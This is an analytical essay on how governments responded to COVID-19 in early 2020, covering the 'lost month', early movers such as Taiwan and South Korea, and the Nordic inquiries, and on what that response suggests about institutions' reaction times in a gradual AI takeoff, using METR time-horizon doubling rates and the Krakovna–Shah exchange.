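The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response carried out a review at the request of WHO's member states. According to its report, *COVID-19* (2021), by the time of WHO's declaration on 30 January, China had reported more than 20,000 confirmed or suspected cases and 170 deaths, and the virus had passed between people in at least four other countries. Any government could therefore have known by then that the disease was serious, contagious and spreading outside China.

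It was still very unclear how deadly the virus was. The 15 percent applied to people sick enough to be in hospital. Among all confirmed cases in mainland China, 132 of about 6,000 had died, or 2.2 percent. Dividing the same deaths by Wu and colleagues' estimate of 76,000 infections gives only 0.2 percent, but most of those people had caught the virus too recently to have died of it. If death came about 24 days after infection, as later studies suggested, the deaths should be divided by the roughly 8,700 people infected by 5 January, which gives 1.5 percent. A careful analyst could have made this correction at the time, though without knowing the exact delay. Even a 1 percent death rate would have meant several hundred thousand deaths in a country the size of the United Kingdom if most people caught the virus.

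Officials also did not know how much people spread the virus before they felt ill. SARS, a related coronavirus that broke out in 2003, infected 8,096 people and then disappeared, because patients became infectious only after their symptoms began and health workers could isolate them in time. Wu and colleagues suspected that the new virus was different and that travellers without symptoms were already carrying it abroad.

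The least certain point was whether any acceptable measure would stop it. To push R below 1, measures have to prevent more than a certain share of transmission:

share to prevent = 1 − 1/R

Wu and colleagues estimated R at 2.68, which meant that measures had to cut transmission by 63 percent to stop the epidemic from growing. The best evidence they could cite came from influenza, where such measures had cut transmission by at most 50 percent. A cut of that size would have left R at 1.3. Stricter measures in China produced evidence in February that a larger cut was possible, but the joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts reported it only near the end of the month. So governments had good evidence of the danger about four weeks before they had good evidence that a lockdown would work.

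The forecasters warned in Medical Xpress' *Modelling study estimates spread of 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) that the true size of the epidemic and its potential to become a pandemic were still unclear.

### Judging the decision without hindsight

A fair judgement of a decision uses only what officials could have known when they made it. Let p be the chance that the virus spreads widely, L the loss that acting now would avoid if it does, and C the cost of acting now. Acting now is worthwhile if

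p × L > C

The probability of spread, p, that justifies acting depends on the action. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that preparing tests, contact tracers and masks costs 0.05 percent of a year's national output and would avoid a loss worth 2 percent if the virus spreads. Preparation is then worthwhile if p is above 2.5 percent. If a month's lockdown costs 2 percent of output and would avoid a loss worth 5 percent, it is worthwhile only if p is above 40 percent.

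In early February an official might reasonably have put the chance of a pandemic below 40 percent, since neither SARS nor MERS, another dangerous coronavirus, had become one. But anyone who had read the Lancet forecast would have struggled to justify an estimate below 2.5 percent.

A lockdown also prevents very few infections if it comes before the virus. *Sweden in the pandemic*, a report by Sweden's Coronavirus Commission, concludes that the virus had hardly spread in the country, if at all, before the last week of February, when travellers probably brought it back from Italy and Austria. A Swedish lockdown in early February would have stopped almost no infections, and the government would have had to keep it in place or impose it again when the travellers came home.

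### The lost month

The Independent Panel's best-known finding is that February 2020 was "a lost month". Only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response after WHO's declaration. Many of the others waited until March, when cases were widespread at home, transmission was reported to be growing elsewhere, or their hospitals were filling up.

The Independent Panel attributed the inaction to two causes: most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while they were unsure how serious it would be, waiting seemed cheaper and less consequential than acting. The calculation above suggests that this reasoning was defensible for lockdowns in early February but not for testing or protective equipment.

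On 30 January, WHO mostly recommended measures that were cheaper than a lockdown. Its emergency committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing in proportion to the risk. It did not recommend travel restrictions. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chinazzi et al.) later estimated that restrictions on international travel had helped slow the spread outside China until mid-February. Most countries made little use of the time this gave them.

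The panel also thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. It argued that WHO could have told countries even earlier to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise. In mid-January, WHO was instead passing on China's finding of "no clear evidence" of such spread. But Italy locked down 39 days after the declaration, so the eight days can account for only a small part of the delay there.

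The panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. This could especially bias its comparison of 28 countries, which it selected to include the best, worst and median death rates. It concluded that countries that recognised the threat early had done much better, but knowing how a country fared makes it easy to see early recognition where it did well and denial where it did badly. The finding about February depends less on this comparison, because the forecasts and WHO's advice were public at the time.

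### Places that moved early

Some governments did act in January and February with the same public information. The table shows when four of them did so.

| Place | First case | Early action | National lockdown announced in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 January | Health officers check passengers on flights from Wuhan from 31 December; emergency command centre opens on 20 January | None |
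| South Korea | 20 January | Officials ask companies to develop tests on 27 January and approve the first on 4 February | None |
| Vietnam | 23 January | Government halts flights to and from mainland China on 1 February and seals off a commune of about 10,000 people on 13 February | 31 March |
| New Zealand | 28 February | Government bars most foreigners arriving from mainland China from 3 February | 23 March |

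By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven Covid-19 deaths, New Zealand 25, Vietnam 35 and South Korea about 900. The United Kingdom, which has fewer people than Vietnam, had recorded more than 70,000.

When New Zealand and the United Kingdom announced their lockdowns on the same day, New Zealand had 102 known cases and no deaths, while the United Kingdom had more than 300 deaths. South Korea had a large outbreak in late February, with 909 new cases on the 29th, and brought the daily number below 100 by mid-March through testing, contact tracing and isolation.

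Several of these places had more air travel from Wuhan than London or any Italian city. Wu and colleagues list the 20 cities outside mainland China that received the most air passengers from Wuhan in early 2019. Seoul received about 6,000 a month, Taipei 5,300 and Ho Chi Minh City 3,300, compared with 1,900 for London. No Italian city is on the list. Bangkok received the most, 16,000, and the Independent Panel counts Thailand among the countries that contained the virus aggressively.

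Experience with earlier epidemics explains some of the difference. SARS had led the worst-affected Asian governments to set up central health agencies with clear chains of command. South Korea learned from MERS, which killed 38 people there in 2015 and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism. But such experience was neither necessary nor sufficient. New Zealand had almost no SARS cases, and Canada did not respond as Taiwan did even though Toronto had one of the worst SARS outbreaks outside Asia.

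Geography helped too. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Vietnam has a long land border with China, and the United Kingdom is also an island.

State capacity is harder to assess, because the existing measures of it failed. Before the pandemic, 98 countries had gone through voluntary outside evaluations of their preparedness, and academics had ranked countries in a Global Health Security Index. The panel found that neither these scores nor countries' own reports to WHO predicted how well they would do. The United States ranked first in the index. According to the panel, the scores took too little account of leadership, trust in government and the ability to respond quickly and flexibly. This is plausible, but pointing to a country's ability to respond quickly does little to explain why it did so.

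Some of what one country could do in February was impossible for all countries at once, because protective equipment was scarce. Early that month WHO's director-general warned of delays of four to six months in supplies of masks and protective suits. By March, manufacturers could meet only about 60 percent of the need. Norway's warehouses for protective equipment were almost empty, according to The Local's *Was Norway ill prepared for the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021). Even if every government had taken the threat seriously on 31 January, some would still have found no equipment to buy. Measures that needed few supplies, such as tracing contacts or quarantining travellers, did not face the same limit.

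### How unusual a good response was

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a good early response was quite achievable. In an online discussion of how governments might respond to AI, he estimated that such a response was between one and two standard deviations from the median government's.

If the quality of responses followed a normal distribution, about 16 percent of the world's roughly 195 countries, or 31, would be more than one standard deviation better than the median, and about 2 percent, or 4, would be more than two. This fits the panel's finding that only a minority acted early, but there is no agreed scale for the quality of a response, so Kulveit's figure is more an impression than a measurement.

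One critic replied that Taiwan, Kulveit's first example, is an outlier. Kulveit answered with a longer list of countries that had done mostly sensible things early on: Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland.

The critic then raised a more serious doubt. If experience of SARS and other special circumstances explain most of the good responses, the variation between countries reveals little about what a typical government could have done. Kulveit accepted that SARS had mattered, but listed four other factors:

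- an adviser with a good understanding of the problem, in place when politicians began to panic
- trust in institutions
- technological capacity
- a government's ability to carry out many things at short notice

The adviser is the most encouraging factor on Kulveit's list, because a country can find an adviser much faster than it can build public trust. But Kulveit based the list on general impressions, and nobody in the discussion tested how much each factor contributed.

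Another participant doubted that Australia belonged among the successes, since it later kept severe restrictions that did great harm. On this view, its early response may have been right by accident, because a government that locks down regardless of the harm will sometimes be right. Kulveit replied that his claim was only about early responses, and that almost every country made mistakes later. That is a fair defence of his claim, but it leaves open whether acting early showed good judgement, which can't be decided without weighing the harm lockdowns did.

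### The charge of haste

Some critics think governments acted too hastily in March 2020. The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee make the best-known version of this argument in *In Covid's Wake* (2025), which argues that governments abandoned years of planning in a panic, copied Wuhan, and imposed measures that were mostly ineffective and very costly. Lee told PBS that some of the measures went against existing recommendations, citing a November 2019 WHO report on ways to slow an epidemic without drugs or vaccines (*Authors of 'In COVID's Wake' on their criticism of the government's pandemic response*). She told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2025) that the spread of lockdowns was "sort of a domino effect" and that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits.

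The Norwegian government told parliament in 2021 that its pandemic plan had advised against restricting the population's activities, because the costs could be huge and the benefits limited. The plan had also advised against closing borders or quarantining suspected cases. The government said its most important decisions had not followed existing plans and had helped Norway do better than most countries.

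Expert opinion before 2020 was not unanimous, however. According to The Boston Globe's *The case against Anthony Fauci*, planners in George W. Bush's administration favoured school closures and quarantines to hold back a virus until a vaccine was ready, but they were very much in the minority. Two of them, Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, also worked on the comparison of Philadelphia and St Louis in 1918. D.A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, was one of their most prominent opponents. He argued that closures would not work, partly because teenagers sent home from school would find other ways to meet.

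Norway's plan and the 2019 WHO report were also written for influenza. The WHO report generally advised against contact tracing, which South Korea and Taiwan relied on heavily. Norway's plan was to slow the virus enough for hospitals to cope, but the government concluded early on that this would be very difficult because infections could too easily get out of control. Departing from a plan made for another disease can be sensible, but a government that does so has more reason to assess the alternative carefully.

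Few governments made such an assessment, and this is the strongest argument that they acted hastily. Norway's inquiry, the Coronavirus Commission, thought the country was right to impose sweeping restrictions on 12 March. But it found that the authorities should have evaluated and documented the measures better, and that they had come under more time pressure than necessary. The prime minister, Erna Solberg, told the commission that the government did not have a longer-term strategy until the end of March.

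The criticisms that governments acted too slowly and too hastily can therefore both be true, and in Norway the slowness helps explain the haste. A government that does little in February has only a few days in March to decide on measures it could have studied for weeks. Macedo and Lee's demand that governments properly weigh risks and benefits is, in practice, a reason to have started earlier.

Their other claim, that the measures did not work well enough to justify the harm, is more contested. A critic in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* objects that they rely on a simple statistical analysis, while the wider research shows that control policies reduced transmission. The critic estimates that the United States could have averted 300,000 deaths before vaccines became widely available. But the critic also says that the choices that saved lives generally fell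 short of lockdowns, so the reply defends action more than lockdowns. *Reflections and Revisionism*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, finds a tension in the book's account of who was responsible. Macedo and Lee blame a "laptop class" of professionals for pushing lockdowns, yet also document how strongly party politics shaped what each US state did.

The Great Barrington Declaration, in which three scientists challenged the lockdowns, has less bearing on the timing of the first response. Magness, one of its supporters, dates it to 4 October 2020, when governments knew far more about the disease than they had in March. The declaration called for protecting the most vulnerable people instead of restricting everyone. Sweden had already tried to protect older people without a lockdown, and its Coronavirus Commission later judged that this had been more of a hope than a workable plan.

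### What the Nordic commissions concluded

Sweden is the most useful case for the argument about cost, because it relied mainly on advice while its neighbours closed much of public life. Sweden's Coronavirus Commission (2022) judged the reliance on voluntary measures fundamentally correct because it left people with more of their personal freedom, but also found that the measures were too few and came too late.

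The commission said that, from the end of February, people returning to Sweden from winter holidays should have stayed at home for at least seven days. It also said that by mid-March the government should have temporarily barred entry to the country and closed shopping centres, restaurants, hairdressers, swimming pools and other indoor places where people gather. Closures on this scale come close to a lockdown, even without an order to stay at home. Sweden did not lower its limit on public gatherings to 50 people until 29 March.

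The commission wanted these early measures partly to gain time. It compared them to a fire service sending enough engines for a major incident and standing some down if it doesn't need them. The analogy suits measures that a government can lift quickly, but is less convincing if the measures tend to stay in place.

The *Coronavirus Special Committee Report*, from a later Norwegian inquiry, endorsed the country's early and powerful response but found that the government was sometimes too reluctant to lift restrictions. By early 2021 there was evidence that outdoor sport did not increase the risk of infection, yet Norway periodically restricted it until December of that year. The harm from acting early therefore depends partly on how quickly a government corrects its mistakes.

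Sweden's commission was not convinced that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns are necessary. It pointed out that many countries that used them had much worse outcomes, though badly hit countries also had more reason to lock down. It also objected that such lockdowns restrict freedom to a degree that only an extreme threat could justify, and that people may not accept them for long.

The death figures can support either side. In the first phase of the pandemic, Sweden had a far higher death rate than Norway, and at times one of the highest in Europe. Over 2020 and 2021 together, its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. The two-year comparison is better for judging Sweden's whole strategy, including its later changes, while the spring figures are more useful for judging the speed of its first response. The commissions agree that early, forceful measures were justified in March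 2020, despite the uncertainty.

### Quick and well judged

A decision can be quick without being well judged, or well judged without being quick. Sweden and Norway provide an example of each combination.

| | Well judged | Badly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | Sweden's economic support, March 2020 | Norway's school closures, March 2020 |
| Slow | Sweden's temporary Pandemic Act, January 2021 | Sweden's infection control, February and March 2020 |

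Sweden's government and its allies in parliament agreed on an extra budget on 11 March, one day after the public health agency raised its assessment of the risk of community transmission from moderate to very high. More support for businesses and households soon followed. The government put speed before precision and used only half of the more than 300 billion kronor it had set aside for the pandemic in 2020. Setting aside too much cost little because the unclaimed money was not spent. Some of the support failed to reach the right people, but the commission judged the strategy correct.

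Norway closed its schools and kindergartens just as quickly, on 13 March. *Scientization Under Pressure*, a study of the role of expert bodies in the pandemic, reports that the Norwegian Institute of Public Health initially strongly opposed this. The institute thought that children played only a marginal part in spreading the virus and that the social harm would be too great. Solberg later named the closures among the early measures she regretted. Because the institute objected at the time, criticism of the closures does not rest on hindsight alone. Sweden kept its preschools and compulsory schools open, and its commission approved of that decision. Measuring reaction times misses a good decision of this kind, because there is no action to time.

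The Pandemic Act let the Swedish government impose wider compulsory restrictions. The commission thought the government needed such powers, but work on the law began only in August 2020, and it came into force in January 2021. The government could have started this work as soon as it found an emergency law from the spring difficult to use.

Sweden's infection control that spring was late and poorly designed, since it depended on shielding older people without a workable way to do so. The same government introduced the economic support in the same weeks, and the commission traced the difference between the two responses to how much evidence officials demanded before acting. They accepted rough economic measures and corrected them later, but wanted proof and precision before acting on infection control.

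## Which measure of speed applies to a gradual AI takeoff

Swedish officials who wanted proof before acting on infection control lost several weeks in early 2020. In a gradual AI takeoff, waiting for proof might delay action by several years, or by the same few weeks with little harm. The outcome depends on which feature of the 2020 reaction would recur, which people who study AI risk were already debating in 2020.

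### The 2020 exchange

Krakovna started the argument with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, which goes through the three advantages that a gradual takeoff should bring.

Governments had experience with SARS, but many failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Similarly, general AI could differ from earlier, weaker systems in ways that make the safeguards used on those systems stop working.

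Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western governments had at least another month of warning while the virus spread in China. They still failed to buy stocks of masks and tests, a cheap precaution against a danger that most people recognised and could easily picture. Krakovna takes this as a bad sign for AI, whose dangers are harder to picture.

The last is a timely consensus that the problem is serious. As late as March 2020, many people still called the virus "overblown". Anyone who acted in time had to act before most others agreed, and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI, since people can keep dismissing each new advance as not real AI.

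Krakovna concludes that a gradual takeoff may not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improve before general AI arrives. In the comments, she said the pandemic response had mildly surprised her, given how competent she had thought institutions were, but had changed her view of AI risk only slightly.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who covered the post in his newsletter, agreed that the response to COVID-19 could have been better. But he saw three differences between the pandemic and a gradual takeoff.

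People usually repeat Shah's point about timing. Most institutions acted in about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. Shah assumed this was too slow for the virus, but thought it more than fast enough for a takeoff that leaves several years for the important decisions. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that the pandemic put governments into a crisis mode in which they decided quickly, and AI may never do that.

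Shah also argued that the pandemic had created new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the underlying causes of misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) would stay much the same as the systems grew more powerful. A commenter, Raemon, objected that governments had failed at problems everyone understood. Raemon's examples were that American regulators had held up testing and that governments had waited three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic was enough to show they should do it immediately. Shah conceded that new problems did not explain these failures.

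Shah also argued that the aim with AI is to prevent failures rather than react to them. He would be pessimistic about any plan that relied on noticing failures in powerful systems and then mobilising institutions quickly. He hoped instead that people would learn from the failures of weaker systems and fix the causes before anyone built stronger ones. The equivalent for COVID-19 would be whatever governments could have done before anyone had heard of it, given what they knew at the time. Krakovna answered that governments can prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening security in laboratories. Shah replied that such steps make pandemics less likely but cannot rule them out.

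He did not claim that institutions would handle AI well. He put the chance of extinction in a gradual takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50 percent, reasoning that people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. Such an agreement would be more like the ozone treaty than a lockdown, so we can learn little from the two months of 2020 about how long it would take.

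### Fast takeoff or slow takeoff

Another commenter, Matthew, thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. The virus had played no part in anyone's life until early 2020 and then suddenly mattered everywhere, while in a gradual takeoff AI systems worldwide would improve bit by bit. He also expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, whereas it had taken months of careful data analysis to show that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu.

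A commenter called Ben replied that the world had seen swine flu, bird flu and Ebola within two decades, so the danger had not come without warning. Krakovna agreed. She had first compared the pandemic to a "medium" takeoff lasting months, and still thought the 2020 reaction was most relevant to that case. She argued that a slow takeoff should be compared with how well prepared countries were for a coronavirus pandemic in the years before 2020.

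This answer starts the clock years earlier, at the outbreak of SARS or the later warnings of another coronavirus. It also makes the date of the lockdowns nearly irrelevant, because a country that had spent 15 years preparing could have locked down on the same day as Italy, or not at all, and still have used its warning well.

Krakovna accepted part of Matthew's objection. She agreed that epidemics do not become steadily more severe the way AI would become more capable, and she counted this as a reason for optimism. But she doubted that people would agree about what came next, even if AI's effects were obvious. If every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would worry more about AI, while others would point out that their own robot had not tried to take over the world.

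### What each side assumes

Shah's argument about timing holds only if an institution that needed two months to respond to a virus would need about two months to respond to AI. Krakovna's argument assumes that institutions would again fail to act on warnings, so they would waste more time if they had more.

We can put both assumptions into one expression. Suppose that a government ignores a threat for w doublings, until the harm is large enough to alarm it, and then takes a further time d to act. If the threat doubles every T, then

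reaction time = w × T + d

A reaction is in time only if it takes less than K doubling times, where K is the number of doublings between the warning and irreversible harm. Dividing by T gives

w + d/T < K

Shah is right that d/T is small in a gradual takeoff, because T is long. But w does not shrink when T grows. A government that waits for a certain level of harm will wait longer if the harm grows more slowly, and will be just as close to disaster when it starts to act. Matthew in effect objects that w would be small for AI, because everyone would see the effects early.

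The reaction of March 2020 fits neither assumption perfectly. Most governments tightened their rules in the same two weeks, regardless of the state of their own epidemics, so many of them were not waiting for a fixed level of harm at home. The number of days between a country's first case and its tighter rules also varied. Italy's outbreak seems to have alarmed many governments, and it is hard to say what would have the same effect for AI.

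### The delays of 2020 at the speed of AI

The nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. By then the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

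Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff provides a second, much slower measure, a four-year doubling of world output. The table applies both measures to several delays from earlier sections and to a law that takes three years.

| Delay | Doublings of time horizon | Growth | Doublings of world output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK lockdown, from WHO's declaration (53 days) | 0.5 | × 1.4 | 0.04 | × 1.03 |
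| Ten weeks | 0.6 | × 1.6 | 0.05 | × 1.03 |
| US financial reform law, from Lehman's collapse (22 months) | 6 | × 70 | 0.5 | × 1.4 |
| Ozone treaty, from the report of the ozone hole (28 months) | 8 | × 220 | 0.6 | × 1.5 |
| A law that takes three years | 10 | × 1,000 | 0.75 | × 1.7 |

If governments reacted to AI in as little calendar time as they did in spring 2020, a lockdown-style order would come before AI time horizons had doubled once. But if a law took three years to pass and the trend held, time horizons would grow in that time from about one working week to about 1,000 working weeks, or some 20 years of full-time work.

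Italy locked down 69 days after Wuhan's first statement, or 23 doublings for a virus that doubles every three days. A reaction that took 23 doublings of AI time horizons would last about seven years, and time horizons would grow roughly eight-million-fold in that period. If it took 23 doublings of output instead, with output doubling every four years, it would last 92 years.

Those 23 doublings exaggerate the delay, because they include weeks in which the virus was hardly spreading in Italy. Italy locked down about 12 days, or four doublings, after its 500th known case. Time horizons take 14 months to double four times. European governments locked down an average of nine days after the first death, or three doublings, which corresponds to 11 months for time horizons.

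Part of Britain's delay may have depended on how fast the threat grew, and part may have been a fixed amount of calendar time. The UK locked down 53 days after WHO's declaration, 35 days of which came before England's first death and 18 after it. If that death was what alarmed ministers, the first 35 days count as a wait of about 12 doublings, and only the last 18 count as calendar time. Against a threat that doubles every 3.6 months, the same government would wait about three and a half years and then act 18 days later.

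The threat would have grown more than 3,000-fold over the whole period, but an observer who timed only the last 18 days would call the government very fast.

Whether a takeoff counts as gradual also depends heavily on which of the two measures of AI progress is used. In the four years that output takes to double, time horizons would double about 13 times at the current rate, growing roughly 10,000-fold. If the danger depends on what AI systems can do rather than on how much the economy produces, a takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's test and still be too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

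### What a doubling of time horizon measures

When infections doubled in March 2020, the number of people who would soon need a hospital bed doubled too. The harm an AI model does has no such fixed relation to its time horizon. A model with a long horizon can be harmless if it does what its developers intend and they control who uses it, while a weaker model may do damage if either condition fails.

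METR calculates the figure from tasks that skilled professionals have been timed doing, or whose length experts have estimated. For each model, it fits a curve relating task length to the probability of success, and finds the length at which that probability is 50%. The tasks in its established set mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any eight hours of a professional's work, since most jobs require background knowledge and working with other people.

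Horizons are much shorter on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

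A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew at the same rate, they would reach any given level only 18 months later. The gap would not change the doubling time, just as missing a constant share of COVID-19 cases did not change the virus's measured doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, T is longer than 3.6 months for the work that matters most, and institutions have more time than the table above suggests.

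The measure covers almost no tasks that call for judgement. Faisal describes a test in which METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. The newest model came close, whereas every model had clearly failed a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time.

The same proportional increase in time horizon also need not reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours,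 though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes, so the problem is smaller for today's long tasks than for the chart's early history.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. On this view, "ten doublings" on METR's scale could mean that the danger has grown a thousandfold or hardly at all.

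The doubling time itself is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the newer figure is as reliable, there would be 9 to 11 doublings during the three years it takes to pass a law. The people who timed the harder tasks may have been more skilled than those who timed the easier ones. This could distort the trend and has not been tested.

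### How many doublings are left

On 18 March 2020, London's officials could calculate that about three more doublings would fill their intensive care beds. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would make irreversible harm possible.

If K were one doubling, institutions would have 3.6 months. Three doublings would give them 11 months, and ten would give them three years. A ten-week reaction that started at once and worked immediately would be in time in all three cases. A law that took three years to pass would be too late in the first two and barely in time in the third. Shah's conclusion therefore requires only a modest assumption about K if an order under existing powers is enough, but a much stronger one if the remedy is a new statute or treaty.

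Even the starting point is hard to date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of one leading model at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. An official who knew exactly which horizon was dangerous could still be off by a year about when models would reach it.

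World output is easier to measure but is no better a guide to K. It would show how much AI had changed the economy, but a dangerous system might appear before or long after output began to grow unusually fast.

### If growth speeds up

The doubling time of a virus in an unprepared population stays roughly constant for the first few weeks, whereas that of AI time horizons has been getting shorter. METR (2026) describes a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

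| Period and source | Doubling time | Doublings in ten weeks | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, METR | 7 months | 0.3 | × 35 |
| 2024, ryan_greenblatt | 185 days | 0.4 | × 60 |
| Early 2025, ryan_greenblatt | 135 days | 0.5 | × 280 |
| November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 0.6 | × 1,000 |

A legislator who began work on a law that takes three years to pass, and who assumed that time horizons double every seven months, would have expected them to grow 35-fold before it passed. At the latest rate, they would grow a thousandfold. Britain's scientific advisers also underestimated growth in March 2020, when they assumed that cases doubled every five or six days. Some of the apparent acceleration in time horizons may come from changes in METR's tasks, since METR found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

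AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

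Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

Forecasts of a slowdown have not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer expand one kind of training as quickly. In November, time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

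A slow reaction falls especially far behind if AI progress accelerates during it. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 months halfway through a three-year lawmaking process, time horizons would double 15 times instead of ten, growing about 33,000-fold instead of a thousandfold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, a larger speedup than in this example.

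A ten-week reaction is less sensitive to acceleration. It finishes within one doubling as long as the doubling time stays above ten weeks, so time horizons could double about one and a half times as fast as they do now before Shah's comparison began to fail. Christiano's test also allows for acceleration. Once output doubles in a single year, a law that takes three years spans three doublings of output instead of three-quarters of one, while a ten-week reaction still spans only a fifth of a doubling.

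### Which benchmark answers which question

People who cite the lockdowns in arguments about AI are often answering different questions, and each question needs its own benchmark.

| Question about AI | Benchmark | What the pandemic can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can an alarmed government act? | The usual pace of institutions | Weeks, for orders under existing powers |
| Would governments use a long warning? | What they did with earlier warnings | Preparations before 2020 and in February 2020 |
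| Would they act before the harm is irreversible? | The number of doublings left | A method, but no figures |
| How much harm would a delay do? | Counterfactual estimates | A method, but no figures |

Shah's two months belong in the first row. They are decent evidence that governments can impose severe restrictions soon after becoming alarmed, but they don't indicate how long governments would take to become alarmed. The 23,000 deaths that an earlier lockdown in England might have prevented belong in the last row. That figure depends on the doubling time, death rate and treatment of one disease, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from a month's delay in responding to AI.

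The second row matters most in a gradual takeoff. When a threat takes months or years to double, a few weeks' difference in how fast an alarmed government acts hardly changes the outcome, but ignoring warnings for years can let every doubling pass before the government acts. This supports Krakovna's choice of evidence, though not necessarily her pessimism, because the record on preparation before 2020 is mixed.

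Most governments had not stockpiled medical supplies, but most had emergency laws that let them lock down without passing a new one. South Korea and Taiwan used their warning well, but both had already had outbreaks of a similar disease.

Later waves of COVID-19 suggest the same limit. According to a follow-up comment on Krakovna's post, the United Kingdom delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant for fear of cancelling Christmas, even though it was known by then that acting early works better. Canada and the United Kingdom responded to the Omicron variant with travel bans after it was already spreading at home. Still, the comment says that governments generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, and cites this as a sign that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles earlier ones.

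## Whether AI would set off a sudden reaction like that of March 2020

A government that can act within weeks of becoming alarmed still needs something to alarm it. In March 2020 the sight of Italy's hospitals seems to have been enough. People who study AI risk disagree about whether AI will produce a similar moment, and whether the reaction would come in time or even help. Their predictions can now be compared with what has happened since late 2022.

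### Why the reaction might be late but strong

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* describes how the short-term aversion to danger it identifies in the pandemic might appear in a gradual AI takeoff. In this scenario, a warning sign gets slightly worse every day for a couple of years. Safety researchers raise the alarm, but most people ignore them. Smaller disasters happen, as SARS and MERS did before COVID-19, but nobody learns from them, and governments and the press say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development either right before the crisis or just after it is too late.

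The post explains how opinion could change suddenly without new information. In February 2020 even worried experts spoke mildly to avoid causing panic. Many people may therefore have been privately afraid while everyone around them looked calm, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Once some people speak openly, others follow, and opinion can turn within days. If AI follows this pattern, it is hard to predict from the public's calm how soon a reaction might come.

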